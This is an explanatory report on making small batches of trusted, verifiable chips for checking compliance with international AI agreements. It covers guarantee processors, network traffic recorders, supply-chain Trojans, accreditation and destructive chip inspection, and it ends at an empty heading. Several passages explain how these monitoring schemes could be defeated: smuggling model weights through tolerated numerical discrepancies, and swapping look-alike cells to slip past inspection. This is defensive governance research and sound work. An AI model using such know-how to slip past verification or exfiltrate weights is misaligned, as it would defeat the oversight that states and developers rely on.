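# Making and sustaining small runs of trusted, verifiable AI chips

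## What are verifiable AI chips, and how many would be needed?

An AI accelerator is a chip, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU), built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. A verifiable chip is one whose design and behaviour someone other than its maker can check. If states or companies agree to limit what they do with AI, each will want evidence that the others are complying. Several AI governance proposals would get that evidence from special hardware in or near data centres. All parties would have to be able to trust that hardware. Only a few thousand units of some of it might be needed, while the factories that make advanced chips are set up to produce millions.

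### From design to data centre

Designing chips and making them are separate industries. The UK's Council for Science and Technology, in its advice on a sovereign AI chip design industry, likens the designer to an architect and the manufacturer to the builder who works from the drawings. It estimates that designing a leading-edge chip costs roughly $50–100 million, while a factory, or fab, costs about $20 billion.

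The designers include chip vendors such as Nvidia and AMD and large technology companies such as Google and Amazon. Their engineers describe the circuit in a specialised programming language, buy ready-made circuit blocks from other firms, and use software from companies such as Cadence and Synopsys to turn the description into a layout, which fixes the place of every transistor and wire. (Nvidia's H100, a widely used accelerator, has 80 billion transistors.) The designer sends the layout to a foundry, a company that makes chips designed by others. The largest foundry is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). The layout is used to make masks, a set of patterned plates that work only for that design. Machines in the foundry's factory, or fab, use the masks to print the circuit onto a disc of silicon, called a wafer, one layer at a time, with etching and chemical treatment in between.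 The process node, or generation of manufacturing technology, limits how fine the pattern can be. Newer nodes fit more transistors into the same area.

The wafer then goes to a packaging plant, which may belong to the foundry or to another firm. The plant cuts up the wafer, mounts each accelerator beside stacks of fast memory from a different company, and tests the result. Server makers fit the packaged accelerators, often eight to a server, alongside ordinary processors and network cards, and the data-centre operator wires thousands of servers together. By then, quite a few companies in several countries have handled the chip, and any of them could in principle have altered it.

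### Trusted, assured and verifiable

"Trusted", "assured" and "verifiable" describe different grounds for relying on a chip, though people often use the words loosely. A chip is trusted if somebody vouches for its maker. The US government does this formally by accrediting companies as trusted suppliers, based on the security of their people, premises and processes. A chip is assured if there is evidence about the chip itself, from its design files, its manufacturing records and tests on the finished product. It is verifiable if people other than the maker can obtain that evidence or reproduce it themselves.

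Assurance and verifiability differ in who can examine the evidence about a chip. Suppose the US Department of Defense (DoD) held excellent records on a chip but kept them secret. The DoD would consider the chip well assured, but a Chinese inspector would have no reason to believe any claims about it.

Nobody yet knows how to make advanced chips fully verifiable. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge it infeasible to check the entire structure of a finished chip from a leading process node, because the techniques that might do so would destroy the chip. In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) reviewed the available countermeasures from design through fabrication and found that no single one gives enough protection. Because of these limits, designers of verification schemes tend to favour simple chips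 with published designs, made on older nodes, and some argue against relying on mutually trusted chips at all.

### Hardware that checks claims about AI use

In this literature, the "prover" is the party whose AI hardware is inspected, and the "verifier" is the party inspecting it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the verifier's job into two parts: confirming that the work the prover declares is accurately described and within the rules, and that there is no undeclared work.

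The accelerator is the natural place to gather evidence, and some accelerators already have security features that can sign a statement about what they ran. Baker and colleagues doubt that these features would withstand attacks by a determined state. Flaws in the silicon usually can't be repaired after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. These problems have led to interest in separate hardware, which a specialist can design for security and add to existing accelerators.

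One such design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) describe in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. Each accelerator shares a sealed enclosure with a small auxiliary chip, now usually called the guarantee processor. All data and instructions passing between the accelerator and the outside go through this chip, so it could count the operations in a training run and sign a statement that the total stayed under an agreed limit, without revealing the model or the data. It could also block work that breaks a rule. Changing the rules would require signatures from an agreed number of parties. If somebody tampers with the enclosure, a self-contained circuit wipes the secret keys, so the hardware can no longer sign anything, and may also permanently disable the accelerator.

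The number of chips needed depends on the version of FlexHEG. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) consider building the guarantee processor into the accelerator's own silicon or circuit board. They expect this to be the most secure option, but it needs the manufacturer's help and doesn't protect accelerators already in use. They roughly estimate that hardware built this way would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace unprotected hardware in frontier AI development. The guarantee processor could instead be made separately and retrofitted, perhaps in place of the network card. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) also allows for a single guarantee processor that manages several accelerators in one enclosure.

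A network recorder checks from further away. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway on the links between a data centre and the outside world. The gateway overwrites the parts of each packet's header where the prover could hide a message, and releases packets on a fixed schedule so that the prover can't hide one in their timing. It also computes a hash of the contents, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the data change but does not reveal them. Only the hashes go to the verifier. Later the verifier picks some at random, and the prover has to produce the matching data inside a secure facility and show that declared work accounts for them. Just 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of catching a prover who misreports one record in a thousand, however much traffic there is.

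The gateway is designed for clusters of 100,000 or more accelerators. Its parts are already on sale and are mainly optical splitters and field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose logic the buyer can configure. The gateway had not yet been demonstrated in hardware when the paper came out in June 2026.

A record of the traffic doesn't show that the declared work produced it. To check that, someone has to rerun a sample of the work and compare the results, which takes accelerators. Baker and colleagues suggest small trusted clusters, where the verifier supplies and operates the machines and the prover controls what information leaves the building. Harack and colleagues suggest a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls mutually trusted infrastructure of this kind "a tall order".

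The accelerators used for re-running may not need to be special. In Cankaya's working draft *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* (2026), ordinary commercial accelerators do the heavy computation under the control of a small, simple device that the verifier trusts. The device gives the accelerators the inputs but withholds the answer that the prover claimed, so a compromised accelerator cannot fake a match without doing the computation. Each party runs its own set-up, and the two check each other's output. If the scheme works, the parties need a trusted controller, possibly an FPGA, but not a trusted accelerator.

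Making a special accelerator for this job could also let a prover leak data. Cankaya and colleagues point out that re-running AI work gives bit-for-bit identical results when the hardware, software and batch size are the same. An accelerator with different arithmetic would give slightly different numbers, and a prover can hide information in whatever discrepancy the verifier tolerates. The researchers put the leak at about 0.1 bits per token (a token is a word or piece of a word). In the worst case, that is enough to smuggle a one-terabyte model out of a 200,000-GPU cluster in under three days. The trusted accelerator would presumably have to copy the arithmetic of the chips it checks or emulate it in software.

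Governments also need trusted chips for their own classified work, apart from any need to check on others. Harack and colleagues assume, for planning purposes, that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI on state secrets. An accelerator for this work has to satisfy only the government that owns it, which is much easier than satisfying two rivals, but it must be a full accelerator and reasonably fast.

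### How many of each

Take a fleet of one million accelerators. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Hardware | Assumption | Units | Process node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee processors | One per accelerator | 1,000,000 | Older node probably enough |
| Network recorders | One per eight-accelerator server | 125,000 | Older node, or FPGAs |
| Accelerators for re-running work | 0.1% as many as in the fleet | 1,000 | Leading node |
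| Accelerators for classified work | Independent of the fleet | Set by one government's needs | Leading node |

The entries for process nodes lean on Harack and colleagues, who expect that most hardware placed outside the accelerator can do without leading-edge manufacturing.

The number of recorders needed is the least settled figure. For inference (running finished models), Cankaya's draft would put the monitored boundary around pods of a few hundred accelerators. At 250 to a pod, a million accelerators would need 4,000 recorders. Training is harder because the accelerators exchange so much data that the boundary may have to enclose the whole training cluster. Baker and colleagues, however, contemplate recorders between individual accelerators, which would raise the count towards a million. The number of guarantee processors varies similarly, from a million at one per accelerator to 125,000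 at one per eight-accelerator enclosure. For re-running, the number of random checks depends on how small a violation the verifier wants to catch and hardly at all on fleet size, so 1,000 accelerators might be enough to check a much larger fleet.

Distrust raises the total number of chips further. In Cankaya's draft, each recorder would ideally consist of several devices from separate supply chains, so that they can check one another. The extra chips are spread across more designs, so no single design gets a longer production run.

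Fabs process wafers, so it helps to convert these numbers into wafers. A standard 300-millimetre wafer fits about 65 chips of 800 square millimetres (close to the size of an H100) or about 640 chips of 100 square millimetres. Ignoring defects, the thousand accelerators would need 16 wafers. If each recorder and each guarantee processor used one of the smaller chips, 125,000 recorders would need about 200 wafers and a million guarantee processors about 1,600. A large fab starts tens of thousands of wafers a month.

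Accelerators for re-running are a low-volume order, and a difficult one because they need the most advanced and expensive manufacturing. The same is true of accelerators for classified work, unless a government buys on the scale of a big AI company. An order for 125,000 recorders would be substantial for an older fab, while 4,000 would be a small run, for which the buyer would probably use FPGAs instead of a custom chip. A million guarantee processors would take few wafers but would not be a low-volume order commercially, because the fixed cost of design, checking and masks would be spread over a million units. The difficulty there is keeping production at that scale open to outside inspection. Pilot batches would still be small, however, and if different makes of accelerator needed different guarantee processors, the million would be split into shorter runs.

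### What demand exists now

So far these orders are hypothetical. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* (August 2026), Tom Milton estimates that the world has spent less than £15 million on technical research into verifying international AI agreements. He counts fewer than a dozen projects and about 15 full-time engineers. Milton runs Amodo, a company in the field, and is arguing for more public money, but he has no obvious reason to understate the number of his competitors. Interest is growing faster than spending. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support work on verification tools.

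Existing projects use commercially available parts. Petrie and colleagues reported in 2024 that a flexHEG proof of concept was being developed with off-the-shelf components, at under $5,000 a unit. Lucid Computing, which develops verification systems, describes a larger trial in *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*. It is fitting FPGA-based prototypes to two servers containing sixteen H100s in total, at a government-funded institute whose own specialists will try to defeat them. The company has allotted 18 months for the trial and says that scaling up to a hundred thousand accelerators is an unsolved problem. Cankaya's research note *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* says that whether secure recorders could be manufactured in quantity is also an open question, and recommends starting with an inference-only pilot. The Oxford Martin AI Governance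 Initiative's Hardware AI Governance Lab expected to release its first design profile in late 2026, with proof-of-concept systems to follow.

Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG to be ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, but on this evidence it will not be. IFP, a US think tank, has proposed a three-year public programme of about $30 million to bring guarantee processors to a mature prototype. It argues that no company has the right mix of skills, resources and incentives to do this alone.

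No law or agreement in force appears to require such hardware either. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, looked at the rules in three jurisdictions. The EU places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, the US had a reporting requirement until January 2025, and the UK relies on voluntary cooperation. All three have depended on self-reported figures from developers, with no independent technical check. Ansari also rated 20 hardware mechanisms for readiness and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature.

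The closest thing to a mandate is the Chip Security Act in the United States. It would have the Commerce Department require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad, without dictating the method. In early December 2026 Eastland reported, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* (2025) describes a popular method, in which a server at a known place sends the chip a signal and the delay in the reply limits how far away the chip can be. The chip proves its identity with a feature that modern GPUs already have. Nvidia has also announced that it will require specialist AI cloud companies outside the US to run its own tracking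 software. Chip makers could therefore probably comply with the act using software and the chips they already sell, without anyone having to order verifiable chips.

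## What must a chip maker do to be trusted?

A buyer of sensitive chips wants integrity, confidentiality and availability. Integrity means that nobody has made a hidden change to the chip. Confidentiality means that the design, and any secrets stored on the chip, do not leak. Availability means that the buyer can keep getting the chip for as long as it needs to. The Department of Defense's *Assured Microelectronics Policy* (2014), a report to Congress, describes the first two as "keep malicious stuff out" and "keep secret stuff in".

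A safeguard that serves one aim can undermine another. Publishing a design helps outsiders look for hidden changes but gives up confidentiality. Some designers add a lock, which is extra circuitry that stops the chip from working until someone loads a secret key. This keeps a foundry from making usable copies, but it also makes it harder for an inspector to work out what the circuit does. Ordering from two foundries protects the supply, but the second foundry could also leak the design.

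### Who could change or copy a chip

A hardware Trojan is a hidden, malicious change to a chip. Researchers have built many in laboratories, but HiPEAC's *Cybersecurity Integrity of Hardware Supply Chains* notes that nobody has conclusively documented one in practice. The threat model is therefore based on who has the access and knowledge to insert one.

*Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the US standards agency NIST, ranks the danger of collusion on a scale from 0 to 10. The danger is 10 if the designer, the integrator (who combines the design blocks) and the manufacturer all work together. It falls to 8 without the manufacturer and to 6 without the designer, so a malicious designer is a greater threat than a malicious manufacturer. Designers know the circuit well enough to hide a change where tests are unlikely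 to reach, while a manufacturer has to add something to a finished layout, which is easier to notice. The scores give only an order, not how much worse one case is than another. Still, the ranking is awkward for AI verification, because the leading accelerator designers are based in the countries that would be inspecting each other.

A circuit block that a chip designer buys from another firm could contain a hidden function or a deliberate weakness. The obvious safeguard is to check the block's full design, but vendors regard that design as their property. Participants at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Optimizing the Air Force Acquisition Strategy of Secure and Reliable Electronic Components* (2016) heard that vendors rarely provide design documents or a record of origin, even for parts as sensitive as random number generators, which cryptography depends on.

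A contractor, or someone who tampered with the design software, could alter the circuit as it is turned from code into a layout. Design companies in a hurry sometimes hire outside firms to do the layout and get back only the finished files, according to *Defense-in-Depth* (2019). The main safeguard is equivalence checking, which proves mathematically that a later version of the design does the same thing as an earlier one. It can't catch problems already in the earlier version. CCC and SRC's *Research Needs for Secure, Trustworthy, and Reliable Semiconductors*, the report of a 2013 workshop, found that such methods were little used when turning the written specification into code. The specification can run to thousands of pages and usually leaves out what the chip should not do.

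The mask maker receives the whole layout and could copy or change it. One altered mask would put the same change in every chip made with it. Buyers can have the masks compared with the layout files and guarded between uses.

A dishonest foundry employee with the design files could work out the circuit and steal it, alter it, or run extra wafers and sell the chips. CCC and SRC consider a Trojan harder to insert at the foundry than during design, and less likely. They also report that foundries adjust layouts to make them easier to manufacture, possibly without telling the designer. A difference between the layout and the chip therefore does not necessarily mean that someone tampered with it.

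Besides locking the design, designers can try to protect it from the foundry by splitting it so that no single foundry makes the whole chip, or by leaving little room in the layout for additions. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (2019) tested layout defences on more than 60 layouts of three open-source designs, against four Trojans. Every defence left the chip open to attack, and some had no effect.

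Packaging plants could swap chips, relabel them, or sell rejects that they should have destroyed. Counting the chips in and out, and accounting for the scrap, makes this harder. A Trojan, however, would have to be inserted before packaging, according to Rekhi and colleagues. They identify testing as a critical stage because a dishonest tester can pass a bad chip. Honest testers may also miss one because, according to CCC and SRC, the industry checks whether a chip does what its designers intended, but not whether it does anything else.

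Next, someone loads the firmware (the chip's permanent software) and any secret keys. Comparing the firmware's hash with that of the approved version exposes unauthorised changes. Keys are harder to protect because whoever loads a key could keep a copy. For a guarantee processor, that would be about as bad as a Trojan, since the holder could forge signed statements about AI training without touching the chip. Having the chip generate its own key avoids this problem if the key generator is sound.

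Finally, a thief or dishonest dealer could replace the chips in transit or sell counterfeits. Participants at the National Academies workshop heard that more than half of the Air Force's replacement parts come from unauthorised sellers on the grey market. This is partly because the original maker has stopped production, so the buyer has to take what it can find. A buyer can avoid this by purchasing a lifetime's supply while the chip is still in production, if it can estimate how many it will need.

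### What US accreditation requires

The Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), part of the DoD, accredits trusted suppliers. According to DMEA's *Trusted Supplier Program*, a trusted source must prevent deliberate or accidental changes to the chip, protect it from reverse engineering and exposure, guard against interruptions in supply, and keep an assured chain of custody.

NDIA's *Building Mission Assurance with Trusted Suppliers* (2024), a set of slides from a defence industry conference, lists the practical requirements. Staff and premises need security clearances, and the company needs process controls, internal and external audits, and systems for managing quality and tracking design changes. DMEA audits the procedures and a separate security agency, now called DCSA, inspects the premises, according to SMT007 Magazine's *Defense Speak Interpreted*.

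Chain of custody means that someone can account for the chip at every moment. NDIA's *Building Mission Assurance with Trusted Suppliers* (2023) describes a supplier that records how it acquired, moved, handled and disposed of all materials and components. The supplier also logs who came near them and keeps them in someone's sight.

A chip maker's ownership also matters, and DCSA (2025) vets companies for foreign ownership, control or influence. A foreign owner doesn't automatically rule a company out, because the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) describes plans by which a company can reduce or remove the risk. The Code also requires a cleared US citizen to supervise security at the site. Even a large fab with a foreign owner can be accredited. SMT007 Magazine describes GlobalFoundries as ultimately owned in Abu Dhabi, yet in May 2023 GlobalFoundries (2023) announced that the DoD had accredited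 its large commercial fab in Malta, New York.

DMEA accredits each site for particular services. *Building Hardware Assurance with Trusted Suppliers* (Chesebrough, 2022) lists nine: design, aggregation (putting several designs on one wafer), brokerage, preparing mask data, mask making, foundry work, post-processing, packaging and testing. In 2014 there were 62 accredited facilities, including 17 foundries. In September 2023 there were 83 accredited suppliers, including 16 foundries, so buyers had more firms to choose from for nearly every service except making the chip.

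An accredited firm may also do ordinary commercial work, so hiring one isn't enough. Chesebrough tells buyers to ask explicitly for the "trusted flow", the secure version of the service, at each stage.

An accreditation also has a category. DMEA's *Microelectronics Trusted Source* (2018), a certificate for the defence company BAE Systems, places BAE in Category 1A, which Defense and Munitions' *SkyWater Technology* describes as the highest. The certificate ties 1A to Mission Assurance Category 1, the top of three grades in an older DoD ranking of systems by importance. The category therefore reflects how important the customer's systems are and doesn't measure the chips themselves. BAE's certificate covers design, aggregation, brokerage, packaging and testing but not foundry work, so BAE would need another accredited company to make the wafers. The certificate came up for renewal after two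 years.

### What accreditation leaves unproved

The certificate "expresses the confidence" of the DoD in an organisation, but it doesn't show that a particular chip is free of Trojans. A cleared employee could still betray the company, and a bad design block from an outside vendor could pass unnoticed through even a secure fab. Good records would help trace such a fault only after someone found it.

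The scheme also has a narrow scope. DoD policy requires an accredited supplier only for chips designed, made or tailored for a specific military use, so it doesn't cover off-the-shelf parts such as standard Nvidia accelerators. A participant in the National Academies workshop pointed out that off-the-shelf parts make up most of the microelectronics in the DoD's critical systems. Even for custom chips, the policy binds only DoD offices, so contractors have to follow it only if officials write it into the contract.

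None of this shows that accreditation is worse than the alternatives. The main alternative is evidence-based assurance, which relies on data about the chip itself. According to an Air Force report, the DoD has said it can't plan a switch until someone proves that evidence-based assurance protects chips at least as well as accreditation.

Accreditation has a more basic flaw for an agreement between rivals, because it protects chips by keeping outsiders away from them, while verifying a chip requires giving some outsiders access to it.

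### What a verifiable chip would add

Flashbots, a cryptocurrency research group that wants secure chips for its own purposes, sets out in *ZTEE2 Supply Chains* what an outsider would need to verify a chip. The design must be open to inspection, and there must be a trustworthy blueprint to compare the chip with and a way of analysing it. Users who can't do the analysis themselves also need a reason to trust whoever does. A maker could help by disclosing designs, giving inspectors access, and providing retained samples and manufacturing records. Each of these has drawbacks, and the reasons below are mostly inferences from how foundries work, since nobody has yet run such a production line.

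Disclosure is easiest for small security chips. Ansari reports that the designers of flexHEG recommend basing the guarantee processor on OpenTitan or Caliptra, both open-source designs. But to compare a finished chip with its design, an inspector needs the layout as well as the source code. The layout normally includes circuit elements that belong to the foundry and that customers see only under a confidentiality agreement. Either the foundry would have to give up some secrecy, or the designer would have to draw replacements, which takes time and probably makes the chip slower. The foundry would also have to disclose its own adjustments to the layout.

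Inspectors in the fab would see other customers' wafers, as well as equipment settings that competitors want. The foundry could screen off machines and escort visitors, or set aside time for the inspected order, but idle machines are expensive. Ilhan and colleagues propose neutral third-party verification authorities. If both sides accepted an authority as neutral, it could examine confidential material and tell them only whether the chip passed, so fewer people would learn the foundry's secrets.

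Samples are necessary because close inspection may destroy the chip. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, notes from a workshop of cryptographers, assumes that it always does. Someone other than the maker should pick the samples at random after production, because the maker could otherwise prepare a few unaltered chips for the inspectors. If a malicious change is in the masks, every chip has it and a few samples are enough. If only 1% of the chips have it, a 95% chance of including at least one of them takes about 300 samples from a batch of a million, or about 260 from a batch of 1,000. Sampling would therefore use up a negligible share of the large batch but about a quarter of the small one. The samples also contain the foundry's process secrets, so the foundry would want a say in who keeps them.

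Manufacturing records could show how many wafers and mask sets the foundry made and where they went. *Silicon Provenance*, from the chip industry's trade association SEMI, describes a continuous digital record from raw wafer to finished device, with digital signatures linking the design files, the manufacturing data and the chip. A signature proves who made an entry and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the entry was true. Detailed records also reveal how many good chips the foundry gets from each wafer, which foundries guard closely. They reduce flexibility too. Foundries like to adjust their processes and move work between machines to keep the fab busy, and an inspector would want an explanation for every change.

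Ilhan and colleagues recommend sharing such data in ways that preserve privacy. The foundry could, for example, hand over only hashes of its records during production, then reveal individual records if an inspector asked for them, much as the network recorder does with traffic.

### Matching the effort to the chip

Hardly any buyer could afford all of this for every chip. Ilhan and colleagues model the threats from design through manufacturing and identify the attacks with the greatest impact. Because no countermeasure is enough on its own, they argue for several layers of protection, with the most assurance for the chips and production steps where a successful attack would do the most harm. They aim to make trust in hardware measurable, using methods that inspectors in different countries can audit.

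The DoD already does something similar for its own systems. Its programmes identify the components whose failure would end or seriously degrade a mission, and concentrate protection on those. The National Security Agency's *DoD Microelectronics* (2022) sets out formal levels of assurance for military chips.

In a tiered system for AI verification, guarantee processors and network recorders would belong in the top tier, because a hidden change in one could defeat the whole check. They are also the simplest chips to inspect. The accelerators that re-run work are much harder to inspect, but they could go in a lower tier if a trusted controller withholds the expected answers from them. Accelerators for classified work are an exception because they need both high assurance and a leading-edge process node, but the government that owns them can rely on clearances and secrecy.

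The level of assurance needed also depends on the adversary. Ansari distinguishes commercial, non-state and state attackers, and argues that governance hardware should be tamper-evident, meaning that interference leaves traces, as with the seals that nuclear inspectors use. Making hardware impossible to tamper with is much harder. Tamper evidence suits an enclosure in a data centre better than it suits a fab, because a Trojan that was in the chip from the start would not break a seal.

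Rivals would also have to agree on which chips belong in which tier. A DoD programme can rank its own components, but in an agreement between states, the verifier has reason to ask for the top tier for every chip, and the prover has reason to resist because its suppliers would have to open their fabs.

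## Can inspection replace a trusted factory?

Inspection can partly replace a trusted factory. Inspectors who take a chip apart can find most changes in simple chips made on older nodes, and designers can make such chips easier to check with almost no overhead. Nobody appears to have published a comparable result for a chip as new and large as an AI accelerator. Because thorough inspection destroys the chip, buyers have to infer that the chips they keep match the ones they took apart.

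### How inspectors take a chip apart

A chip is a stack of layers. The transistors are in the silicon at the bottom, and above them are layers of metal wiring joined by short vertical connections called vias. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026) reviews 187 papers on reconstructing a chip's circuits from the chip itself.

Inspectors first remove the package, usually by dissolving the plastic in acid. They often sacrifice one chip, cutting through all its layers to measure how thick each one is. They then strip the layers one at a time by etching, polishing or bombarding them with ions. They have to keep the surface flat and stop before they damage the layer below. They photograph each layer with a scanning electron microscope, which shows much finer detail than a light microscope. Each picture covers only a small patch, so software joins overlapping pictures into an image of the whole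 layer and lines up the layers. Software then identifies the wires, vias and transistors and works out what circuit they form.

An inspector who has the layout files can compare them directly with images of the chip. Designers build most logic from standard cells, small ready-made circuits that each do something simple, such as inverting a signal. Software can go through the layout cell by cell and check that the chip has the right cell in each place.

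Mistakes at one stage of inspection carry over to the next. Dust can hide part of the circuit, and uneven polishing can wear a layer away. Karadağ and colleagues found that perfect results require several samples of the same chip, and that people will still have to correct the software's output by hand. They also tried to reproduce published results from the 30 sets of tools and data that researchers had released, and succeeded with only seven. This is a problem for AI verification because a rival state would want to repeat the analysis itself.

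### A test on four chips

In 2023 Endres Puschner, Thorben Moos and colleagues tested how well this works. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* describes the set-up. Moos had designed chips at 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres during his doctorate. A foundry had already made them, so he altered the design files instead of the chips, which creates the same kind of mismatch. The rest of the team then searched for differences without knowing what or where they were.

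The inspection detected 37 of the 40 changes. All three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip, where a speck of dust can cover a whole row of cells. The inspection also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells.

Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, give a breakdown for 24 of the changes, in which one standard cell replaced another. They also searched the same images with their own method, which identifies each cell by the positions of its vias.

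| Node | Cells replaced | Missed in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Missed by new method | False alarms with new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 | 0 | 136 | 0 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | Over 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 6 | 3 | 343 | 0 | 91 |

The new method found every replaced cell, but on the 65-nanometre chip it also misidentified thousands of bright spots as vias. Someone has to check each false alarm by eye. The 2023 false-alarm rate was about one per 3,000 cells, which is manageable for these chips, but at that rate a chip with a billion cells would produce over 300,000 false alarms.

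In this test, the team photographed only the lowest layers, so it would have missed a change confined to the wiring above them. The replacement cells were also chosen at random, whereas a real attacker would look for cells that are hard to tell apart.

### Cells that look the same

At every node, Dorschel and colleagues found pairs of cells that do different things but have identical or nearly identical via patterns. The 28-nanometre cell library had five identical pairs, and the 90- and 40-nanometre libraries had one each. The closest pair at 65 nanometres was nearly identical. The two cells in a pair usually do opposite things. For example, one passes a signal on unchanged and the other reverses it.

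To show what an attacker could do with this, the researchers laid out Ibex, a small open-source processor, at 28 nanometres and swapped two of its cells. The processor then treated all software as having the highest level of access, so any program could have read its secret keys. They did not manufacture the altered chip. Testers might have caught this Trojan, because it would show up as soon as a program tried to do something forbidden. A Trojan that waits for a secret trigger would be harder to catch, but would need many more swapped cells.

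Better microscopes would not solve the problem, because the cells become more alike as they shrink. The researchers expect this trend to continue at newer nodes, although they had data from only one library at 28 nanometres.

Designers can fix this by leaving the look-alike cells out of the chip. Excluding nine cell types from the 28-nanometre processor made it 0.013% larger, with a speed and power penalty of less than 0.05%. The foundry could still swap in one of those cells, but it would no longer resemble anything that belonged in the design. The designer of a guarantee processor could easily adopt this rule from the start.

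### Newer nodes and automated analysis

Public research lags far behind the industry. Karadağ and colleagues found only four papers on chips with fin-shaped transistors, which manufacturers introduced at 22 nanometres in about 2012, and none on the design that began to replace them in about 2022. Current AI accelerators use fin-shaped transistors or newer ones, so the published evidence barely covers them. Government laboratories may well be ahead, since these techniques are mostly used in practice for national security and supply-chain checks, but secret methods would not convince a rival.

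Machine learning speeds up image analysis, but it needs many labelled examples, and chip makers rarely release pictures of their products. To get around this shortage, Lee, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Data Scarcity and Confidentiality in Hardware Assurance via Synthetic Generation*, started with 505 pictures of a smart-card chip and generated 5,000 artificial ones. A model trained only on the artificial pictures identified features in real pictures better than the same model trained on 350 real ones. However, the test involved only one chip, and the labels treated as correct came from another algorithm, which was 99% accurate on metal layers but only 86% accurate on the layer that contains the transistor gates.

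Organisations could instead train a model together while keeping their pictures private and sharing only updates to the model. Lee, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Potentials and Pitfalls of Applying Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance*, found that this works better than training alone and improves as more organisations join. The researchers also reconstructed the private chip pictures from the updates, which would worry foundries and any two states pooling data on each other's chips.

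### What X-rays and infrared can add

X-rays can show the inside of a chip without stripping its layers. The sharpest method, ptychography, moves a narrow X-ray beam across the chip in overlapping steps, and a computer reconstructs the structure from how the rays scatter. Repeating this from many angles gives a three-dimensional picture.

In 2017 Holler and colleagues imaged part of an Intel chip using X-rays from a synchrotron, a particle accelerator the size of a building. *Attentional Ptycho-Tomography (APT) for three-dimensional nanoscale X-ray imaging* (2022) gives the resolution as 14.6 nanometres on 22-nanometre technology. According to *SLS-2*, an article about the Swiss synchrotron they used, the region was only about 10 micrometres across. A chip of 100 square millimetres contains more than a million regions of that size, and one the size of an H100 contains about ten million.

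A later version of the technique tilts the chip, which suits its flat shape. *Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits* (2023) reports a resolution of 18.9 nanometres on a 16-nanometre chip. The technique typically needs several hundred beam positions at each of a few thousand viewing angles, and the paper uses machine learning to cut the time needed by a factor of up to 9.6. That resolution is still too coarse for the newest chips. Node names no longer match any real measurement, but Flashbots' *ZTEE* puts the spacing of metal lines at the 2-nanometre node at about 20 nanometres, and the lines themselves are thinner.

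Laboratory machines are far more convenient but produce less sharp images. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) puts the resolution of commercial X-ray tools at 300 nanometres to 1 micrometre. Experimental ones reach 100 to 150 nanometres, but some need destructive preparation. In *A tabletop X-ray tomography instrument for nanometer-scale imaging* (2023), Levine, Alpert and colleagues imaged part of a 130-nanometre chip without cutting that part out, but they had to put a layer of platinum on the wafer to generate the X-rays.

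For now, X-rays seem best suited to spot checks. Inspectors could examine one small, critical part of a chip, such as the circuit that generates its secret key.

Infrared imaging is cheaper and can cover a whole chip. Infrared light passes through silicon but not metal, so a camera behind the chip can show which areas have no transistors. It can't show the wiring or what each transistor does. Flashbots suggests using it to look for larger Trojans. For example, a trigger that responds to one particular 64-bit number needs more than 400 transistors, which may be enough to show up. But the back of the chip has to be exposed, which rules out some coatings that protect against tampering.

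### Changes to dopants

Dopants are impurities that a fab adds to silicon in tiny amounts to control how it conducts. They come in two types, and a transistor works only if each region has the right one. A fab could make a cell always give the same output by using the wrong type in a small area. Every transistor, via and wire would keep its shape. An ordinary electron-microscope picture mainly shows shapes and materials, so the altered cell would look normal.

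Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues described Trojans of this kind in 2013. A year later, Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues showed that an electron microscope can reveal differences in dopants after all. Flashbots therefore counts dopant changes among what destructive inspection can detect. But Dorschel and colleagues expect that getting good dopant pictures across a whole chip would be costly and difficult, and they left such changes out of their study. The earlier test, with its result of 37 out of 40, didn't include any either, because Moos altered only layouts.

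Electrical testing may catch some dopant Trojans. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* argues that these Trojans are so simple and so hard for the attacker to control that tests after manufacture can find them. This is plausible when the altered cell makes the chip give wrong answers, but less convincing when the change makes a chip's secret key easier to guess, because the key could still look random. The circuits that generate keys are small, so inspectors could reserve expensive dopant imaging for those.

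### How many chips must inspectors destroy?

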